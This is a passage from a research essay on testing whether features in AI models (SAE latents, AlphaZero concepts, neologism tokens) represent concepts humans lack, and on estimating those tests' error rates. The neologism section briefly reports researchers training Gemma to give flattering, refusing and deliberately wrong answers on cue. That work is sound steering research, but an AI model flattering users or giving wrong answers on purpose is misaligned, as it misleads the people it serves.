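| The lexicon has a gap or a poor vector | a latent for lice, if the vector for "louse" is unreliable | add words from more languages and rebuild weak vectors |
| The parts combine by another rule | a sibling of the opposite sex | try a fixed list of other rules |
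| The feature has no meaning in the ordinary sense | where the next comma goes | change the latent's value and observe the output |
| The SAE created the unit | one stretch of a curve of years | retrain with other seeds and sizes, and test groups of latents |
| The concept is new | no confirmed example | rule out the other explanations first |

Several of these can be true of one latent. The remainder is also a direction, so researchers can investigate it by collecting the texts whose activations extend furthest along it. Suppose they fitted the Einstein latent with "scientist", "German" and "famous", and the texts for the remainder were full of words starting with a capital E. They would then have explained more of the latent without finding a new concept.

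## Can a new concept be shown by teaching it or using it?

Chess players recognize many patterns that nobody has named, so comparing concepts with words is of limited use in chess. Two lines of research look for machine concepts, or try to communicate them, without comparing them to a vocabulary. In one, researchers extracted concepts from a chess program and tried to teach them to grandmasters. In the other, researchers taught a language model new words and asked it what the words meant.

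### Finding concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and it plays better than any person. It has a neural network that estimates which moves are good and who is likely to win, and a search procedure that uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts behind AlphaZero's plans. They started with positions from its games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separates two such strong versions was probably learned late in training, so people are less likely to know it already.

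For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it explored and rejected. They then looked for a vector v that satisfies:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ holds the network's activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ holds them at the same step of a rejected line. Of all the vectors that satisfy this, they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most of the entries zero. (As written, a vector of zeros would qualify, so the method must also require some margin between the two sides.)

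Suppose there are only three activations, with these values:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen line | (2, 5, 1) | (1, 7, 2) |
| Rejected line | (1, 6, 0) | (2, 5, 1) |

Only the third activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so the method would return v = (0, 0, 1). If the third activation tracked how much room White's pieces have, the concept would be something like "gain space".

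### Can another network learn it?

Many vectors that the method finds fit only the position they came from. To remove these, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They collected other positions where the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version about the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

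Students that trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random test positions, so the training seems to have improved their chess in general as well as their grasp of the concept. Filtering with this teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The researchers then calculated a novelty score for each remaining concept:

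novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

Each error is the part of the concept vector that a fixed number of basis vectors can't reconstruct, like the remainder in a regression on words. To get the basis vectors, they ran AlphaZero's network on positions from either grandmasters' games or AlphaZero's own, and found the main directions in which its activations varied. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of basis vectors they tried. This filter removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

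The score shows which set of games fits a concept better, but not whether either fits it well. Here are two made-up concepts:

| | Error using human games | Error using AlphaZero's games | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Concept B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Human games account for 90% of concept B and only 10% of concept A, but the two have the same score. The share that human games leave unexplained seems more informative than the difference. The test may also be biased, because the concept vectors come from AlphaZero's games, and even a familiar concept extracted from those games might fit them slightly better than human games. Researchers could check this by extracting some well-known concepts from AlphaZero's games and counting how many pass.

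A more basic problem is that human games are an imperfect record of human concepts. Grandmasters know many ideas that rarely appear in their games, because they consider them unsound or because their opponents anticipate them. A pattern could also appear in thousands of games without anyone having noticed it. So a positive score shows that something is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but human players may already have the concept and rarely use it.

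Schut and colleagues' broader evidence for new concepts has the same limitation. In one late layer, the network's activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, so at least 412 dimensions occur only in AlphaZero's games. More varied positions alone don't explain the difference, since the raw positions from AlphaZero's games spanned slightly fewer dimensions (728) than those from human games (730). But a dimension isn't a concept, and familiar ideas in unusual combinations could also produce extra dimensions.

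### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three stages, usually with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

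| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

(The last gain should be about 9 points, since 7 of 15 is 47%.) Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%.

That is a large improvement for people who already play at the highest level, but it was measured on very few puzzles. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If the ten that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would have been about a 5% chance of at least eight rising. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the variation between the 13 concepts implies at least 0.3. The improvement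 is probably real, but less certain than the reported figures suggest.

I would worry more about the lack of a control group.

The study had no control group of grandmasters who attempted both sets of puzzles without the lesson, or after studying unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. The student networks had a control of this kind, but without one for the grandmasters, they may have learned the specific concepts or just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they point out that players this strong routinely look for non-obvious moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

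### What the grandmasters learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defense of Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points for 6 by the usual values. White then stands better if Black's pawn is on h6, and is losing if it isn't.

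In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas. Across the four puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two.

Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but Schut and colleagues say the way these ideas combine surprised the grandmaster. They also compared the concept's vector with vectors for human-labeled concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. This is a little like componential analysis, but a link shows only that two concepts are related or tend to occur together, not that one is part of the other.

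So the concept could be new as "prime number" once was, a useful combination of familiar parts. Or the grandmaster may already have had the concept and misjudged when it works. A player can think of a queen sacrifice and reject it after miscalculating a later move, and AlphaZero calculates far better than people.

How quickly someone learns a concept is also evidence about whether it was new to them. Children learn slowly in Carey's account of counting, but a grandmaster who picks up a concept from four puzzles probably already had most of what it requires. If the grandmaster failed to learn it, that would be much weaker evidence that they lacked what it requires, because four puzzles isn't much teaching.

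Teaching can still show that people can use a concept nobody has managed to define, which typology can't show. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. A semantic map wouldn't help here, because there are no words from other languages to put on it.

### When human concepts are hard to find

Another way to look for unfamiliar concepts is to check where familiar ones disappear. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess model that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used *probes*, small models that learn to predict from a network's activations whether a concept is present. They probed for six concepts, including control of the center and knight outposts, where a pawn protects a knight deep in the opponent's territory.

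In the early layers, Lomasov and colleagues' best probes were right about 80% to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Probes trained on ordinary chess also did worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. For knight outposts, accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift toward "alien representations".

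This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. A failed probe shows that one method couldn't read a human concept from a layer, but not that the layer contains a different concept. The last layers of a chess model have to produce a move, which may no longer require a general fact like who controls the center.

The concept may also still be there in a form the probe can't read. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) explains that a layer can't create information about a position, only make it easier or harder to extract. For example, a probe that takes a weighted sum of activations could miss a concept like Awajún *uma*, which compares two properties.

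A probe can miss information that is present in the activations, as one of Lomasov and colleagues' own probes did. It reads the activations on every token, including the one that a simpler probe uses, and with the right settings it could copy the simpler probe exactly. But training did not produce those settings, and it identified pawn play in the center only 67% of the time, compared with 82% for the simpler probe.

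Human concepts also don't always fade in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues trained probes for many human chess concepts on AlphaZero's network. For many of these concepts, probe accuracy rose over roughly the first ten layers and then stayed level through the last ten. One exception was a standard score for the value of each side's pieces, which became harder to predict from the later layers as training went on, even though AlphaZero was getting stronger. This decline probably doesn't mean that AlphaZero had stopped keeping track of its pieces.

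### Teaching a model a new word

In chess, a good idea wins games. Language models have no comparable measure of success, but people can ask them questions. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for giving a model a new word and asking the model how it interprets it.

A language model stores a vector, called an *embedding*, for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers add one new token and train only its embedding, which starts as a copy of the embedding for an ordinary word, such as "single". Each training example has a prompt and two answers. The prompt is a question followed by "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" is the new token. One answer shows the concept, and the other is an ordinary answer that doesn't. Training makes the answer that shows the concept more likely, both in absolute terms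 and relative to the ordinary one.

For their main experiment, they used Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters and trained a separate word for each of seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. Each word had 2,100 training examples. They measured success by how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples the new word closed:

gap closed = (new score − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

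For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A prompt that brought the average down to 15.8 would close (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65%, of the gap.

The next step is to ask the model what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms and gave it a 12-part questionnaire, with questions such as what "~concept" responses are like. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the questionnaire answers into one long instruction.

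Since a model can make things up, they then checked each description by replacing the new word in the prompt with the synonym or the long instruction and measuring how much of the gap the replacement closed. This is much like Wierzbicka and Goddard's test for definitions, but it uses the model's behavior instead of speakers' judgments.

| Trained concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
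|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Figures above 100% mean the model went further than the training examples did. The last column makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because it shows only the best of several synonyms tested. The model's first synonym closed only 25% of the gap on average.

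### What a substitution shows

If a description in ordinary words produces the behavior as well as the new word does, that is good evidence that ordinary words can express the concept, at least well enough for that behavior. The test is useful because it doesn't require a lexicon of word vectors or the right rule for combining them.

A failed description does not show that a concept is new. The model could follow a new word for frequent use of "like" without being able to describe it. The word closed the whole gap, while the long description closed only a third of it. Yet the concept is ordinary, since the instruction that produced the training examples was just to use the word "like" as much as possible.

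A description can score well and still be wrong. The one for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, but its instructions are to be unhelpful, cut answers short, misspell words and perhaps reply with random characters. Following them will certainly produce bad answers, but they don't describe what "factually wrong" means. Many different instructions can have similar effects on a single score, so researchers should test a description on several measures before concluding that it matches the concept.

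Another problem is that many of the synonyms resemble the word whose embedding the researchers started from. The words for flattery, refusals, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" all started from "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and its synonyms for the wrong-answer word were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. So the synonyms may partly reflect the starting word rather than the meaning acquired in training. Researchers could check this by training the same word from several starting points and keeping only the synonyms that recur.

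### When "lack" means "be brief"

The best-known result came from an informal experiment with the word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms, one was "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they have similar effects on models but seem, to a human reader, unrelated.

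*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, reports that asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. In that respect, "lack" describes the trained word better than the phrase the researchers had in mind.

However, Gemma's explanation for the synonym was made up. It described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "lack" along with "no", "absence" and "void". The effect on length is still real, but some of it may come from the form of the request. Asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap for short answers, although accuracy has little to do with length. Asking for "a record answer" left the number of sentences almost unchanged, so not every word has this effect.

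The connection between lacking something and being brief may not be limited to machines. English speakers use "short" for both, as in "a short speech" and "short of milk". This doesn't explain why Gemma responds to "lack" as it does, but it is a reason to use typology to check other languages before calling any synonym machine-only.

### The trained concepts were human ones

None of the seven words stands for a new concept. The researchers created the training examples with plain English instructions, such as "Be as concise as possible." They also trained words for five equally familiar topics from the AxBench benchmark, including islands and payments. The experiments show that a model can learn a word for a concept people already have and often describe that concept, but not what would happen with a concept people lack.

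A later experiment by Hewitt and colleagues comes closer. They trained a word for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. People can understand this definition, but they couldn't reliably pick out such answers by reading them. With the new word, Gemma produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. In their earlier position paper, they similarly trained a word for a model's own notion of a good answer. Words like these would be the most interesting to ask a model about, though a standard that people find hard to apply could still be a mixture of familiar qualities, such as brevity and common words.

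Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on a different model, Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and their word for answers suited to children closed 69.2%. Plain English instructions closed 94.8% and 85.7%, so the new words had no clear advantage for concepts that English can already express. The words also combined poorly, closing only 23.4% of the gap for suitability to children when a prompt asked for both at once.

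When Park and colleagues asked their model to describe the new word it had been taught for child-friendly answers, it sometimes invented other words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new token, which had never appeared in an answer during training. The model explained "Poornessily" as making things simple and easy to understand, which is what the trained word already meant, so "Poornessily" doesn't seem to name a concept that English lacks.

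Researchers could use the same method to study a latent. They would increase the latent's activation while the model writes, train a new word on the resulting texts, and test whether any description can replace the word. For comparison, they should do the same for latents with well-understood meanings. The word would represent only the latent's effects on the model's output. A latent that fires on an unusual category of text but barely changes what the model writes would therefore give them almost nothing to train on.

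## How could the tools be combined, and how often would they be wrong?

No single tool can rule out every ordinary explanation for a feature that looks like a new concept. For example, searching for a matching word would identify a feature for older brothers, but wouldn't help with one that fires on years ending in 3. Researchers could run several tests in order and treat a feature as a candidate only if none of them turns up an ordinary explanation. The sequence proposed below combines existing methods, but nobody appears to have run all of it, so its error rates are unknown.

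1. Check that the latent reappears when researchers retrain the SAE, and that changing its value changes the model's output.
2. Set aside latents that respond only to formatting, grammar or the spelling of tokens.
3. Look for a word with the same meaning in any language.
4. If the latent covers several senses, check whether they form a range that a word could have.
5. Try to reproduce the latent from a few words in the reference lexicon.
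6. Write the best description available and test whether it can replace the latent.

### Deciding which latents to test

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a way to measure whether a latent reappears when an SAE is retrained. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents had a match in either nearly all of them or almost none.

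The unstable latents, which almost never reappeared, mostly responded to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable latents. Switching off unstable latents also harmed the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even though the researchers switched off four times as many to make up for their firing less often.

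Requiring stability would therefore remove many latents that aren't worth a linguist's time. It could also remove something interesting, because the unstable latents as a group covered much the same directions in every SAE. Researchers should test the whole region these latents cover before discarding any of them, as with latents for neighboring stretches of a curve.

To check that a latent affects the output, researchers could use a control from Liu and Deng, who set a latent to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing another latent that fired at the same position and had a direction of the same length. But researchers shouldn't also require the latent to promote a cluster of similar tokens, such as "trust", "trusted" and "mistrust", because a latent that does so represents something we already have a word for, and a latent for a new concept might well fail that test.

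It would be safer to exclude a latent only if it clearly follows form instead of meaning. Researchers could test this by rewording or translating the texts that activate it and seeing whether it still fires. However, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes how a latent in a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest values, can drop out after a rewording that preserves meaning because its value falls just below the cutoff. This happens mostly to rare latents. Researchers should therefore also check the latent's value before the cutoff is applied.

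### Searching for words and testing descriptions

Colexification databases cover too few senses to settle whether a word exists, so a researcher would also have to search dictionaries and grammars. A language model may not be reliable enough to do this search. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) turned a database of 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions about their structure. GPT-4o answered 37% correctly, which was worse than always choosing the most common answer. It did worst on languages with little text online, which are also the languages where a researcher is most likely to overlook a word. Newer models may do better.

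Letting a model read the sources works better. Yang, Hammerly and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists*, built an agent that answers questions about a language by searching a reference grammar. On 25 grammars, its best score was 70.7 out of 100, compared with 62.5 for always giving the most common answer. Its mistakes included a kind that would be serious in a search for new concepts. Where experts had recorded that the evidence was insufficient and the agent disagreed, it answered "absent" 67% of the time and "present" 31% of the time. An agent that did this with dictionaries would report that a language has no word when the dictionary simply doesn't cover the subject. (The study was about grammar, so error rates for word meanings could be different.)

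A latent can also match no word because it is only part of an ordinary concept. Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched latents in image models to concepts that people had labeled. Allowing several latents to match one concept consistently worked better than pairing them one to one. Kim and colleagues look for arbitrary splits before assessing descriptions, because each half of a split concept can look fine by itself.

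The range test and the regression on words would work as in earlier sections. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried a demanding version of the final step, substitution. They had a language model read descriptions of 32,768 latents and predict which ones were active, then fed the predictions back into the original network. This took 327 million predictions for a single layer, which is a good reason to leave substitution until last. The network performed about as badly as it did when the layer's output was replaced with zeros.

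The main problem was false alarms. Only 32 of the latents were active at a time. If the predictions had been correct for 99% of the inactive latents, they would still have included more than 300 false alarms. They were correct for roughly 80%, which implies about 6,500 false alarms. Most of these latents presumably stand for ordinary things, so a failed substitution is evidence of a new concept only if ordinary latents pass the same test.

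A description can also fail in different ways. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) separately measures whether a description can generate texts that activate a latent, whether it fits texts already known to activate the latent, and whether it predicts what the model writes when researchers increase the latent's value. For example, the description "any text" would fit all the known examples but would rarely generate a new one.

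### Controls and planted concepts

Researchers would need to run the same steps on features for which they know the right answer:

| Control | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A latent for something with a well-known word, such as rain | A word matches |
| A random direction | Rejected in the first step |
| The sum of two unrelated latents, such as "carburetor" and "grandmother" | Polysemantic |
| A human concept whose words are missing from the lexicon | New |

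Random directions match no word and have large remainders, so the linguistic steps alone would classify nearly all of them as new. This is why the order of the steps matters. Sums of unrelated words cause a different error. Two words can reproduce "carburetor" plus "grandmother" perfectly, so the regression would classify it as a recombination. To avoid this, researchers have to check whether the words in a combination are related.

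The last control is a *planted case*. Suppose researchers choose "blue or green", which Vietnamese speakers call *xanh*. They first average the model's activations for words with this meaning to get a test direction. They then remove the concept from the reference lexicon, along with every language that has a word for it, and run the linguistic steps on that direction. (Tests of the first two steps would need an actual latent that fires on both colors.)

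The correct answer depends on which words are left in the lexicon. If "blue" and "green" are still there, the test should classify the direction as a recombination. If the researchers remove those too, the test should classify it as new, but the program might still build it from "turquoise", "grass" and "sky". There is no obvious point at which to stop removing words, so it would be best to remove related words gradually and report when the answer changes. Removing whole languages also makes every other feature harder to match, so researchers should repeat the test on ordinary latents with the smaller lexicon.

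Planting answers has a precedent in *Pando* (2026), which planted a decision rule in a model and checked whether AI agents could work out which inputs the rule used, such as a car's price or horsepower. For the most complex rules, the agents found only 27% to 46% of the relevant inputs. Measuring those misses required knowing the rules in advance.

If the test detected 80 of 100 planted concepts, its true detection rate for such concepts would probably be between 71% and 87%. But every planted concept is a human one that the model learned from human writing. A concept that people lack might be further from every word and easier to detect, or the SAE might split it into pieces that fail the stability check. Planted cases can't show which is more likely, because they only measure how well the test finds human concepts missing from a lexicon.

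### What each result would mean

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The latent doesn't reappear or has no measurable effect | None about concepts, though its region may be worth testing |
| It follows spelling or formatting regardless of meaning | Not a candidate |
| A word matches it and applies to the same texts | People already have the concept |
| No word matches, but its senses form a connected range | At most a new grouping of familiar senses |
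| A few related words reproduce it, and a description can replace it | A recombination, which people may or may not have thought of |
| A few unrelated words reproduce it | Probably polysemantic |
| Words don't reproduce it, but a description can replace it | People can express it, and the rule for combining words was probably wrong |
| Words reproduce it, but no description can replace it | Unclear, because the description may be poor |
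| Nothing explains it, and many ordinary latents also fail | The test is too weak to distinguish them |
| Nothing explains it, and ordinary latents almost always pass | A candidate for a new concept |

In this invented example, a latent fires on unpaid debts, overdue library books, unanswered letters and unclosed brackets. A labeling model describes it as "miscellaneous text", and the description gets a poor score.

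The latent reappears in 18 of 20 retrained SAEs. Setting it to zero makes the model less likely to write that someone repaid, returned or replied, and the effect is much larger than that of zeroing a control latent. It also fires on translations of the same sentences, so it isn't just detecting certain tokens.

The closest word the researchers find is German *offen* ("open"), which speakers use for unpaid bills and unanswered questions, but also for open doors, which don't make the latent fire. English *outstanding* covers debts but not brackets. The researchers can't find a semantic map that includes these senses, so they record no result for the range test.

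A program then fits the latent with "begin", "owe", "wait" and "finish", giving "finish" a negative weight, which leaves a remainder of 0.55. Ordinary words that the researchers removed from the lexicon typically leave 0.60, and random directions leave 0.93. Finally, a researcher describes the latent as "something has started and still needs to be completed". Predictions based on this description preserve 80% of the latent's effect on the output, about the same as for latents with well-known words.

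The latent is therefore a recombination. If the remainder had been 0.90 and the description had preserved only 10% of the effect, the latent would have been a candidate for a new concept, but whether to believe it was new would depend on how often ordinary latents give the same result.

### How many of the candidates would be new?

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features and 100 of them are new concepts. If the test flags 80% of the new concepts (its *sensitivity*) and 5% of the other features (its *false positive rate*), it flags 80 new concepts and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 ordinary features. Only 80 / 575, or about 14%, of the flagged features are new concepts.

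The test would still be useful, because about one in seven flagged features would be a new concept, compared with one in 100 features picked at random. But any given flagged feature would probably still be ordinary. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test would flag only about 10 ordinary features, and 89% of the flagged features would be new concepts.

The share also depends on how many new concepts there are:

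| New concepts among 10,000 features | Share of flagged features that are new, at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 7% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and researchers couldn't tell by counting the flagged features. The test flags about 575 features if there are 100 new concepts and the false positive rate is 5%, but also if there are no new concepts and the rate is 5.75%. Researchers would have to know the false positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point to tell these two cases apart.

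To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to test about 3,000 latents with known words and get no false positives. CLICS 4 has only 1,730 senses. A larger dictionary could supply enough words, but someone would have to confirm that each latent matched one.

Requiring a feature to fail several tests before it counts as a new concept lowers the false-positive rate, though probably by less than multiplying the error rates suggests. If each of four tests wrongly failed 20% of ordinary features and their errors were independent, only 0.16% would fail all four. But the errors may not be independent, because a rare latent may have too few examples for a good label, a reliable range or a useful description, and so fail several tests for the same reason. Extra steps also discard some new concepts. A new concept with a 95% chance of getting through each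 of six steps has only a 74% chance of getting through all six.

Statisticians have methods for directly limiting the share of false finds. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied one to latents that might help a classifier tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. Each latent gets a decoy that has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no extra information about the reviews. The classifier can use both, and the method keeps the latents that the classifier relies on much more than their decoys. With a target of at most 10% false finds on average, the method kept 129 of 512 latents.

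Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. A latent for cooking might be real and still not indicate whether a review is positive. The method also needs examples with known answers, in this case reviews that people had labeled. New concepts have no such examples, so researchers can't use the method directly to limit the share of false finds.

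### How reliable are the labels and descriptions?

The range test depends on sorting sentences by sense, and even experts find this difficult. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked three lexicographers to choose dictionary senses for words in 363 sentences. The researchers had picked sentences where AI models' answers differed from the existing labels, so these were harder than usual. All three lexicographers chose the same sense in only 35.5% of cases. In a sentence about a court ruling, for example, they disagreed about whether "evidence" had its legal or everyday meaning.

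When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, agreement among all three rose to 63.1%. The best AI model was right on 95.6% of a full set of 4,861 items, but on only 66% of the hard items that the lexicographers had settled. Merging senses raised this to 87%. Some of that gain was automatic, because fewer options make agreement easier, but merging senses at random gave only about half the improvement.

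A coarser comparison grid would therefore give more reliable results, but it would hide latents that divide a familiar sense in a new way. Using several models to check each other wouldn't solve the problem, because they probably share many of the same mistakes. With the merged senses, the models agreed with each other much more than with the lexicographers (0.93 compared with 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

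Judging whether a meaning is new may be harder still. In *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), pairs of people who labeled how scientific terms had changed in meaning agreed only 56% of the time. People reviewing candidates for new concepts might disagree just as often, so several people should judge each candidate independently.

The scores for automatic descriptions are less stable than they look. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents in each of two models, using several random samples of text. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. Reliability was about zero for the common method of correlating predicted and actual activations. For the simpler task of deciding which texts activate a latent, it was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. The ten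 best-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The average score hardly changed between samples, so a researcher who looked only at averages wouldn't notice the instability.

This is a serious problem for anyone who starts by collecting the latents with the worst descriptions. Averaging over more samples can help. If one sample has reliability r, the average of m samples has reliability:

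mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Van der Ben and colleagues count a reliability of 0.75 as good. Reaching it would take averaging 14 samples if a single sample's reliability is 0.18, and about 40 if it is 0.07. If a single sample's reliability is zero, averaging doesn't help.

A good description score doesn't show that a latent fires on everything its description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to the ones that activate a latent. Of 1,347 latents with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples, so poorly written texts don't explain the failures.

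A latent that fires on an arbitrary half of the sentences about watermelons covers a category that no language has a word for. If the test classified all such latents as new, they alone would produce a false positive rate of about 6% among these well-described latents. Researchers could screen them out by generating similar texts, but Tian and colleagues could apply their method to only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled from a very large SAE. The others fired too rarely or didn't fire reliably on shortened versions of their examples.
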